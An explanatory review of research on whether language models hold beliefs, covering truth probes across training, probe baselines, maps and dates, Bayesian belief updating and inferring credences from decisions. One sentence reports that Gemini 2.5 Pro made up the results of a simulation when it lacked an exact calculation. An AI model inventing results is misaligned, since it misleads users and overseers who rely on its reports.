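2. Training makes the contributions of a subject and its correct attribute roughly opposite. "Capital of France" and "Paris" nearly cancel, while "capital of France" and "Rome" leave a large remainder.
3. The state is therefore shorter after a true pair than after a false one.
4. Normalisation stretches the short state more than the long one. This magnifies the model's prediction for the second attribute, so it is more confident after a true pair.

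Normalisation also lets a linear probe read truth from the state. Suppose part of the state is the same for every sequence and has length 1. After a true pair nothing else is left, so the total length is 1. After a false pair there is also a remainder at right angles to the constant part, which brings the total length to 2. Normalisation rescales both states to length 1, so the constant part is 1 after a true pair and 0.5 after a false one, and a linear probe can detect this difference.

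In the simplified model that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones before normalisation. The state at that point is the sum of one contribution from the subject and one from the attribute, so the states for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Since a linear probe only computes weighted sums, its scores for the true pairs and for the false pairs also have equal totals, so it can't score both true pairs above both false ones.

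The jump doesn't look like an artefact of the metric. AUC averages over many pairs of examples, so it normally changes little when the activations change little. The model's confidence, a continuous measure, also shifted at about the same time. The reported curves are averages over five random seeds, and they would have risen gradually if the seeds had jumped at very different times.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with two, five or nine layers on real facts in English, such as who works in which field, and the models went through the same two phases. But the researchers trained each model on a single type of fact and deliberately paired true statements with true ones and false with false, so the training data was much more regular than ordinary text.

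### A truth signal that grows gradually

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the two phases in Pythia 6.9B. Each test item had four factual statements, and the ones before the last were either all true or all false. The probe had to tell which kind of context it was. They also recorded how often the model's top prediction correctly completed the last statement:

| Training step | Probe AUC | Last statement completed correctly |
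|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.467 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.587 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.667 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 0.754 | 66% |
| 60,000 | 0.802 | 77% |
| 120,000 | 0.835 | 84% |
| 130,000 | 0.783 | 86% |
| 143,000 | 0.831 | 88% |

Here the truth signal grew gradually and started long before memorisation levelled off. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, when the score first rose above chance, it gained only 0.00006 per step on average. The dip at step 130,000 is probably noise. An untrained network can't track truth, so its score of 0.383, rather than at chance, suggests these figures can be off by a fair amount.

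Ravfogel and colleagues think the difference arises because new facts keep appearing throughout Pythia's training, whereas the small model's training presents all its facts early on. If so, the smooth curve could be an average of many small jumps, one for each group of facts, like the hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues found in arithmetic. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test this by following separate groups of facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up over many layers. The mechanism may be different there, in which case we can infer little about large models from the jump in the small one. They tested only 15 checkpoints, so a modest jump could also have fallen between two of them.

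The probe detects whether the surrounding text was true, which is different from whether the model treats a particular statement as true. A reader can notice that a website is full of errors without having a view on its latest claim. A model can hardly detect a false context without comparing some of the statements in it with stored information, but a high AUC doesn't show which statements it compared.

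The artificial experiment also uses "true" in a limited sense, since the correct attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in training. A model trained on text full of a popular misconception would presumably treat the misconception as true. That matters less for a test of belief than for a test of knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that models use the signal. In Llama 3 8B, the correct completion of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, the correct completion usually became more probable, even after a misleading context. They ran this test on one fully trained model, so it doesn't show when in training the signal begins to affect the output.

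### How far the truth signal extends

If a model had a single representation of truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. This is the uniformity standard, one of four that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for beliefs inside a model. Poulis and colleagues tested it on four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

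A probe trained only on sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", also separated true from false statements about cities surprisingly well, with an average AUC of 0.96. The two kinds of sentence share no obvious feature of wording, so the probe had probably found something close to truth, or at least correctness.

In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUC was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false sentences above true ones. The same probe handled both kinds only from the middle layers onwards. A researcher who tested only an early layer and only sentences without "not" would have wrongly reported an excellent truth signal.

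The signal also failed to carry over to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements that count the cities in lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changed the truth direction, leaving it almost unrelated to the original in many layers.

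A probe can also score well by detecting words that happen to appear more often in true sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each probe with a "floor", the score that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input text without using the model. For a set of truth probes by Marks and Tegmark, the floor was near chance on most topics. But it reached 97% to 99% on statements about which of two numbers is larger, so a probe's success on those statements shows little about the model.

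Truth probes pass a stricter version of this test. When Garg trained the text-only classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish-to-English translations, it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The published probes were right 97% of the time, so wording can't explain their accuracy.

Garg didn't test the Pythia probe, but the probe's below-chance score on the untrained model is a partial check. An untrained model's activations still depend on the words in the text, so a probe can sometimes score well on them when the wording reveals the answer.

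Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They found that:

- **Accuracy** was strong in large models.
- **Use** had good support, because steering along the probe's direction reliably changed what models did.
- **Coherence** was moderate across models.
- **Uniformity** was achievable when the probe's training data covered diverse subjects.

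Probes on single attention heads gave especially good results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays.

Their finding on uniformity is compatible with the failures Poulis and colleagues report, because each of those probes was trained on a single task. But a probe trained on many subjects may have combined several representations, each covering a few subjects, into a direction that works for all of them, rather than finding a single representation.

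The strong result for accuracy concerns large models, so it doesn't show how well smaller models in the same family would meet the four standards, or whether models come to meet them all together or one at a time. Even for someone who accepts all four standards, a large model that is strong on accuracy but only moderately coherent could be a borderline case of belief.

Representations of what people in a story believe have a similar weakness. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) reports that probes found these representations in 12 language models, but that the representations were sensitive to the prompt's wording.

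### Maps and dates

Beliefs are mostly about particular things in the world, such as where Los Angeles is. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave models the names of places, people, works and events and trained linear probes to predict where or when each belonged. They measured success with R², the share of the variation that the probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. These are their results for three sizes of Llama 2, a family from 2023 that is now old:

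| What the probe predicted | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

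Every score rose with size, but most rose only a little because the smallest model already did well. Scores also rose with size across six Pythia models, from 160M to 6.9B. Llama 2 did far better than Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to its having been trained on much more text (2 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion).

The largest gain on places was for New York City, but it may not reflect a better map. Garg found that short runs of letters in a place's name, which can reveal a borough or street number, predict its location in the city with an R² of 0.33. The 7B and 13B models scored below that, and the 70B model scored within the margin of error. For places worldwide, the letters alone scored 0.61, but the model's activations clearly added information. Across the world and US tests, the probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between the letters' score and a perfect one.

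Even a good score can exaggerate how map-like the representation is. A model might only register which country a place is in, and the probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and then asked the probe to locate places there. They measured the error as the share of places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than the place it was trying to locate, so that guessing would give 0.5:

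| Model | Error with the country included in training | Error with the country left out |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| 13B | 0.068 | 0.156 |
| 70B | 0.071 | 0.164 |

The probe usually put an unseen country in roughly the right direction but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents position itself. On this stricter test, increasing model size from 7B to 70B made almost no difference.

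Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the models use information about places and dates. They found individual neurons (calculating units) in Llama 2 whose activity tracked one or the other. Fixing one of these neurons in the 7B model at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

Sometimes a probe fails because it is trained to detect the wrong feature. Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A linear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. Garg shows that this is worse than remembering who placed each disc and ignoring all the flips, which gives 80%. But when researchers trained a linear probe to classify each square as holding the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or neither, it reached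 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The network represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was. When a probe finds nothing in a small model, the model may therefore still represent the information in a form the probe was not trained to detect.

### Keeping track of what a text says

Models also have to track facts that first appear in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models a list that assigned a one-word task to each of several people or things, followed by distracting text and then a question about one of them. They tested whether a probe on a middle layer could read the right task from the model's activations. Guessing at random among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 17% of the time.

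In the 160M and 410M models, the probe's accuracy stayed near this baseline throughout training, while in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models it ended between 65% and 71%. Final accuracy hardly changed between 1B and 6.9B, a nearly sevenfold increase in size.

Among these studies, this is the clearest candidate for a jump with size, but the 410M and 1B models are not close in size, and there was only one training run at each size. The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the 410M model's failure, because a second version of the experiment, with the layer chosen using separate trials, again found no clear improvement during training.

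The choice may still affect how strong the signal looks. In the second version, the probe's accuracy on the 1.4B model rose from 26% to 97% during training, but the model's own answers were right only 61% of the time at the end of training. When the model answered wrongly, the probe was right in 95% of cases. This model would therefore show much more evidence of belief on a representational account than on a dispositional one.

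Steering became more effective over the same period. Ravulapalli and Chadha took trials the 1.4B model had got wrong and pushed its activations towards the answer the probe had read from them. This corrected 3 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 174 of 271 at step 143,000. A random push of the same size corrected 21 of the 271. Better probe readings could explain some of the improvement, since a push towards a wrong answer is unlikely to help. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the result doesn't show that the model uses this direction without steering.

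Models retain stated facts better than they track changes to a situation. In one test, a text lists the contents of several boxes and then describes changes to them. Probes recover the original contents with 54% to 87% accuracy, but the current contents with at most 29%. A model with these results has a record of what the text said earlier, which is a poor basis for saying that it has a belief about where things are now.

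Results were better for short computer programs that change the value of a variable. Probes on six models often recovered the current value even when the model's answer was wrong. But they never beat the model's own scores for the possible answers, so they found nothing that wasn't already reflected in those scores.

### Probes that stop improving early

The shape of a probe's curve can depend on how easy the test is. Reblitz-Richardson followed four probes through the early training of OLMo 2 1B and also measured how well a simple classifier did from the words alone:

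| What the probe had to tell apart | Accuracy from words alone | First step at which the probe reached 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral character that depends on how words combine | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

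The more the words revealed, the earlier the probe succeeded and the higher its final accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson describes the first two curves as sharp transitions and the other two as gradual. But even the first curve rose over a few thousand steps, from an average accuracy of 59% before training to about 75% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000.

From then on the first probe had almost no room to improve, so its score couldn't show whether the representation was still changing. A researcher who relied on it would judge the checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 36,000 equal. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much noise it took to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%.

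This measure was nearly flat after Reblitz-Richardson corrected for the size of the activations, so the probe's early plateau probably hid very little in this case. Before the correction, the amount of noise needed fell by about three-quarters between steps 4,000 and 36,000, which seemed to show a large change. But the same noise matters less when activations are large, and their size varies between layers and over training.

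A second experiment gives the objection more support. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint at step 1,000 and trained three copies further, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong" and one on the writings of Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% for all three. But the copy trained on repeated moral statements tolerated the least noise, even after the correction, though the difference between it and the copy trained on fables was barely statistically significant. Two models can therefore get nearly the same probe score even when the signal is more robust in one than in the other.

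## Changing an answer when the evidence changes

Belief seems to require more than steadiness. On Helton's view, a believer must also be able to change their mind. Researchers test this in language models by putting new information in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how much confidence in an answer should change with new evidence. For two rival claims, the new odds should equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the first is true than if the second is. If the claims start out equally probable and the evidence is three times as probable under the first, the odds should become 3 to 1 in favor of the first.

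### Updates that match a model's own probabilities

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) test whether models update in the way their own probabilities require. In one of the study's ten categories, a model completes the sentence "My favourite author is", and the researchers record the probabilities of names such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. They then insert "I prefer reading social observers" before the sentence and record the probabilities again. They also reverse the order to measure how probable "social observers" is after the speaker has named each author.

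Suppose a model first gives Shakespeare four times the probability of Austen, and considers the phrase "social observers" six times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. Reading that phrase should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by six, from 1:4 to 3:2. If Shakespeare is still twice as probable afterwards, the model has only doubled the odds.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the update a model should make and the one it does make. For evidence *x* and rival answers *c*₁ and *c*₂:

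BCC = Corr(expected update, observed update)

expected update = log [P(*x* | *c*₁) / P(*x* | *c*₂)]

observed update = log [P(*c*₁ | *x*) / P(*c*₂ | *x*)] − log [P(*c*₁) / P(*c*₂)]

In the example, the expected update is log 6, or 1.79, and the observed update is log 2, or 0.69. Imran and colleagues calculated the correlation over 6,460 such comparisons for each model. They also fitted a line through the points, whose slope would be 1 if the updates were the right size:

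| Family | Parameters | BCC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14B to 1.6B | 0.477 to 0.595 | 0.351 to 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21B to 12B | 0.505 to 0.681 | 0.340 to 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7B to 10.3B | 0.594 to 0.688 | 0.295 to 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2B to 8B | 0.658 to 0.739 | 0.381 to 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.1B to 14.8B | 0.667 to 0.743 | 0.390 to 0.482 |

The BCC rose with size in every family, except that GPT-2 XL did no better than the smaller GPT-2 Large. Across all the models, the BCC correlated strongly with the logarithm of the parameter count (r = 0.906). If Pythia's rise were spread evenly over a series of models, each with 1% more parameters than the last, the BCC would increase by about 0.0004 at each of about 400 steps. The sizes tested are too far apart to rule out a small jump, but the figures show no sign of one.

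Size is not the only thing that matters, however. The 1.2B Llama model scored 0.658, almost as high as Pythia 12B.

Every model also updated too little. Pythia 12B's slope of about 0.4 means its updates were typically like the one in the Austen example, where the odds doubled instead of growing sixfold. The BCC can't detect this, because a model that always made a tenth of the required update would have a perfect correlation. Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, since random variation in the expected updates flattens the fitted line even when a model responds correctly on average.

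Imran and colleagues also followed four Pythia models through training. The BCC tended to rise, but the trend was not statistically significant. With so few models, this is weak evidence that the curve is flat. Still, nobody has yet shown that the smooth rise with model size also occurs across checkpoints, which form the more finely spaced series.

It is also unclear how much the BCC has to do with belief. The test above concerns a speaker's taste in novelists rather than a fact about the world. A model could score above zero just because mentions of social observers and Jane Austen tend to occur together, in either order. Imran and colleagues did not test untrained networks, which would have shown what score a system that clearly has no beliefs gets. They acknowledge that word probabilities may be a poor guide to the credences that shape a model's behavior.

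### A test that found little improvement

An earlier comparison of two OpenAI models gave a less encouraging result. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events and checked whether the forecasts fitted together. To test Bayes' rule, they used 51 pairs of events, A and B, and asked for four probabilities: A, B, A if B happens, and B if A happens. The answers should satisfy

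P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A),

because each side is the probability that both events happen. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two sides and counted anything above 0.2 as a strong violation. If a model gives A 40%, B 50% and each event 60% if the other happens, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.24. The square root of the difference is 0.24, a strong violation.

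They ran three other checks as well. The shares of strong violations were:

| What the forecasts should do | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Stay the same when the question is reworded | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Never let a world record get worse over time, or a running total fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

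GPT-4 did much better on everything except Bayes' rule, where the difference was five pairs of events and could easily be due to chance.

Imran and colleagues suspect that the scoring hid an improvement. A score based on the size of errors rewards vague answers. A model that answered 50% to every question would never violate Bayes' rule, while a model that gives confident forecasts can violate it by a larger amount. If GPT-4 was both more coherent and more confident, the two changes could have cancelled out in the score. The BCC doesn't reward vagueness this way, because a model that never updates has no updates to correlate.

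This explanation is probably incomplete. A model that always answered 50% would also pass the checks on opposites and rewordings, yet GPT-4 improved greatly on both. Another proposed cause is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Imran and colleagues reply that this would have spoiled their own results too. The studies are also hard to compare because Imran and colleagues read probabilities directly from models that only continue text, while Fluri and colleagues asked chatbots to reason and then state a number.

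A model that becomes more consistent in one way may not become more consistent in another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, again a difference of five pairs.

### Answers that should change but don't

A model's probabilities can shift without changing the answer it gives, so other researchers test the answer itself. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built the Belief-R problems from a classic psychology experiment. In one problem, a model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads that she will study late if the library stays open. People tend to say now that she may or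 may not study late, since the library might close. In a matching problem, the extra sentence says that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, and people tend to keep the original conclusion.

Wilie and colleagues tested whether about 30 models would change a conclusion when new evidence called for it. Larger models were better at drawing the first conclusion. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters did little better than a simple baseline, while those with more than 6 billion got at least 75% right. But most of the smaller models that passed this stage made almost none of the revisions they should have made. Larger models made more, but the ones that were better at changing a conclusion were often worse at keeping one. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo was right on 17% of the problems that called for a change and 87% of those that did not, while Mixtral 8x22B was right on 35%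 and 37%.

GPT-4 Turbo's average of 52% was among the best, but a model that never revised anything could score 50%. These models are now old, and the test is not entirely fair, because the question is what *necessarily* follows. In formal logic, the first two sentences guarantee that she will study late, whatever the third adds. A model that keeps its answer may be following formal logic rather than failing to revise.

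Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, used small edits meant to leave less room for interpretation. A model judges whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain, and then judges it again after an edit to the premises. The edit adds a supporting fact, adds a fact that defeats the conclusion, removes a fact that the conclusion depended on, or adds something irrelevant. The fourth column below covers only cases where the first answer was right and should then have changed:

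| Model | Right before the edit | Right after it | Kept an outdated answer | Answered "uncertain" after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95% | 85% | 20% | 35% |

The smallest model answered "uncertain" to everything after the edit. It was right 40% of the time only because "uncertain" is sometimes the correct answer, such as when the edit removes a necessary fact. The 1.7B model gave definite answers but often kept them when it should not have. It was always right when the edit added support for a conclusion and always wrong when the edit removed support or added a defeating fact. The 4B model was no better at giving up outdated answers.

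The samples are tiny. The two smaller Qwen models each faced 30 problems, while the 4B model and Phi-4-mini both faced a different set of 20. The 4B model got only 13 of its first answers right, so its 60% can come from at most ten cases. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so the results can't show that the curve is flat between 1.7B and 4B. The gap between the 4B model and Phi-4-mini is larger, and since the two are about the same size, it suggests that training matters here too.

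### How much evidence an answer is worth

How far an answer should move depends on the evidence already behind it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses should give heads a probability of 50%, and so should someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 tosses. After one more head, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. (With no initial assumption about the coin's bias, the probability after *k* heads in *n* tosses is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).)

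*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction the *content* of a belief. A belief's *weight* is the number of new observations it is worth. The two people's beliefs have the same content, but their weights are 2 and 40.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues told models about 64 tosses and then showed them 16 new ones, of which a quarter or three-quarters were heads. They calculated how strongly the final answer followed the share of heads in the old tosses (*a*) and in the new ones (*S*). The weight is then

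*w* = 16 × *a* / *S*.

For an ideal observer, *a* is 0.78 and *S* is 0.195, which gives a weight of 64.

The models saw the old tosses either as a full list or as a summary giving the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence. Li and colleagues tested nine models and told them to answer directly, without reasoning first. When they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, the 64 old tosses had these weights:

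| Model | Listed | Summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 27 | 25 |

There is no sign that the weights get closer to 64 as models grow. Within the Qwen3 family, the weight of a list rose from 32 at 8B to 53 at 32B, then fell to 28 at 235B. Li and colleagues also asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and an ideal observer's answers to the two questions would be equivalent. Across both questions, the 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when listed and 9 to 151 when summarised. The 397B model gave the lowest weight for a summary.

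Size did make one difference. On the next-toss question, the three largest models gave similar weights to lists and summaries, so the form of the evidence mattered less, although both weights were too low. But these models use only 10 to 22 billion of their parameters at a time, so the range of sizes is narrower than it looks.

In five of the six smaller models, a list and a summary that at first produced the same answer produced different answers after the same 16 new tosses. This matters for a dispositional account of belief because two copies of a model can agree on the probability of heads but differ in how they are disposed to respond to evidence. A test that records only current answers would not detect this difference in their beliefs.

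### What changes when a model writes out its reasoning

The weights came close to the right value when models reasoned before answering. In the three models tested this way, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67, whether they were listed or summarised. For Qwen3.8 27B, on the next-toss question, the weight of a list rose from 28 to 63 and the weight of a summary fell from 107 to 67. The models wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the sum. When they miscounted, they usually based the answer on the wrong total. One model counted 26 heads in a list that had 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%.

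Li and colleagues infer that the models keep no separate record of how much evidence supports an answer, and that they estimate it from the text each time. Writing the totals into the text gives them reliable figures to use.

Newer commercial models did better, but they can't be placed in the series because their developers don't publish their sizes. With reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms of evidence a weight of 58 to 64. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a list a weight of 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning users can't switch off, gave both a weight of 66.

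In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal found a similar effect of reasoning on harder problems. They invented families of proteins and told models exactly how probable each experimental result was for each family. The models had to identify a hidden protein's family by choosing experiments and updating their probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, all five models ended up with a probability for the right family more than 30 percentage points below an ideal agent's. With reasoning, which three of the five could use, the probabilities were almost exactly right. When the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of a simulation, but it came close to the ideal agent once it could run real code.

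Filbry and colleagues also looked for sets of forecasts so inconsistent that anyone who bet on them would be sure to lose money. When they asked for each forecast in a separate conversation, usually more than half of the sets had this flaw. When they asked for all the forecasts in one conversation, the share of flawed sets fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B produced only one flawed set out of 30. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs.

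These results make it harder to order models by their ability to revise. In Li and colleagues' test, letting a 27B model reason improved its updates more than replacing it with a 397B model did. Training can also make models of equal size differ in this ability. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of one 9B model on a task that required inferring a traveller's preferences from earlier flight choices. The original version matched an ideal adviser's recommendations about a third of the time, no better than guessing. The match rate was 69% for a version trained on the travellers' actual choices and 84% for one trained on the ideal adviser's recommendations.

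Helton's requirement does not settle whether written reasoning should count. A person who needs a pencil to keep a tally can still change their mind, so it seems unfair to deny a model the same help. But someone who thinks belief depends on what is inside the model may give more weight to the direct answers.

### How one ability can produce different curves

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they measure. Imagine a family of models that start out treating a claim as four times as probable as its denial. They then see evidence that should make the denial four times as probable as the claim, so the odds should fall by a factor of 16. The models differ only in how much of this update they make, measured on a logarithmic scale:

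| Share of the required update | Odds afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 to 1 in favour | True |
| 45% | 1.1 to 1 in favour | True |
| 55% | 1.1 to 1 against | False |
| 70% | 1.7 to 1 against | False |

The odds change smoothly, but the answer flips when the share passes 50%. If each model makes the same share of the update on every question, its BCC is 1, so the BCC curve is flat. A researcher could therefore report a gradual rise, a sudden jump or no change in the same four models.

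The real studies also test different skills. The BCC depends on whether updates are in proportion to the evidence, while a correct weight depends on how much the old evidence counts relative to the new. Imran and colleagues found that models typically updated too little, but most of the models Li and colleagues tested gave the old tosses too little weight and so moved too far towards the new ones. A model could therefore improve on one test and get worse on the other.

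This makes "can change its mind", like "intelligent", vague in more than one respect. If Qwen3 1.7B does accept new support but ignore the loss of old support, it is a plausible borderline case. More testing could show exactly when it revises its answers without settling whether it counts as able to change its mind.

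## Predicting many answers from one inferred belief

Interpretationists credit a system with beliefs when doing so helps an observer predict its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into an experiment. They asked a language model many different questions about one uncertain fact, inferred a single degree of belief from some of its answers, and used that number to predict the rest.

### Sixteen questions about one unknown

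They used three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each:

- The model reads a patient's age, medical history and other details, taken from a US health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- The model reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The unknown is whether a particular player is one.
- The model reads the materials from a social science experiment. The unknown is whether the average response was higher in Condition A than in Condition B.

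Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely the unknown was, with the answer given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no criterion, and the other 12 combined four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) with three ways of stating them. For the 20% threshold, the question might tell the model to screen anyone whose risk is at least 20%, tell it that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or offer a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average result should give the same answer to all three.

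Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 15% risk. It should accept bets that win 19 or 9 points, which break even at 5% and 10%, and decline bets that win 4 or 2 points, which break even at 20% and 33.3%. An observer who saw only these decisions could infer a belief between 10% and 20%. If the model declined the 9-point bet and accepted the 4-point bet, no single probability would fit both choices.

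Real answers are noisier, because a model picks its words partly at random. Smolin and Wilder therefore assume a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, that makes each decision more or less likely. For decision *j*,

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*p*) = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]. The value of β sets how sharply the decision depends on *z*. Together, α and β set the threshold, the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely. For a threshold of 20%, the formula gives these chances of a yes:

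| *z* | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 57% | 75% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The method also assumes that the probability a model states equals *z* on average, which puts *z* on a probability scale. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas for each model on about four-fifths of the cases. On the rest, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

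### Why a yes must become more likely as *z* rises

If answers could depend on *z* in any way, one number could describe almost any behaviour. For example, a model might recommend screening whenever it has stated an even percentage. An unrestricted formula could predict its decisions perfectly, but nobody would explain them by what the model believes about the patient's kidneys. Requiring β to be positive rules out such a formula, because a higher *z* must then always make screening more likely.

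In a blog post, Wilder makes the general point that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to it. He concludes that a test of belief needs some standard for how a rational agent would behave.

The standard comes from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which proves that if an agent roughly maximises its expected benefit, it will satisfy the rule about rising choices and its belief will contain all the information about the unknown that its decisions reflect. If a model states the same 15% risk for two groups of patients but diagnoses only one group, and that group turns out to be sicker, the model must have acted on something that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found some sign of this in all 16 combinations of model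 and medical task tested, though the effect was small for the strongest models. In Smolin and Wilder's study, *z* left out very little in capable models.

Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions of their method, one with two hidden numbers and one that let the effect of *z* follow a more flexible rising curve. Neither predicted noticeably better than the original, so one hidden number seems to be enough for these questions.

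### Results for strong and weak models

The main score is the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. For yes-or-no answers it equals the AUC used to score probes, and random guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

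This score does not measure credence, so a model that is unsure about most patients can still score well if its decisions fit its uncertainty.

The main test is lenient in one respect, because it fits a separate threshold for every question. A model told to screen at 20% can still get a perfect score if it always waits until *z* reaches 40%. Weaker models showed this kind of mismatch, with thresholds that differed between the three ways of stating the same decision and were often higher for bets. That could be reasonable risk aversion, as Smolin and Wilder note, but the differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

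A stricter test used the thresholds stated in the questions and predicted answers for a way of stating the decision, or a kind of problem, that had not been used to fit the formula. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, with AUCs close to 1, but became much worse for weaker models.

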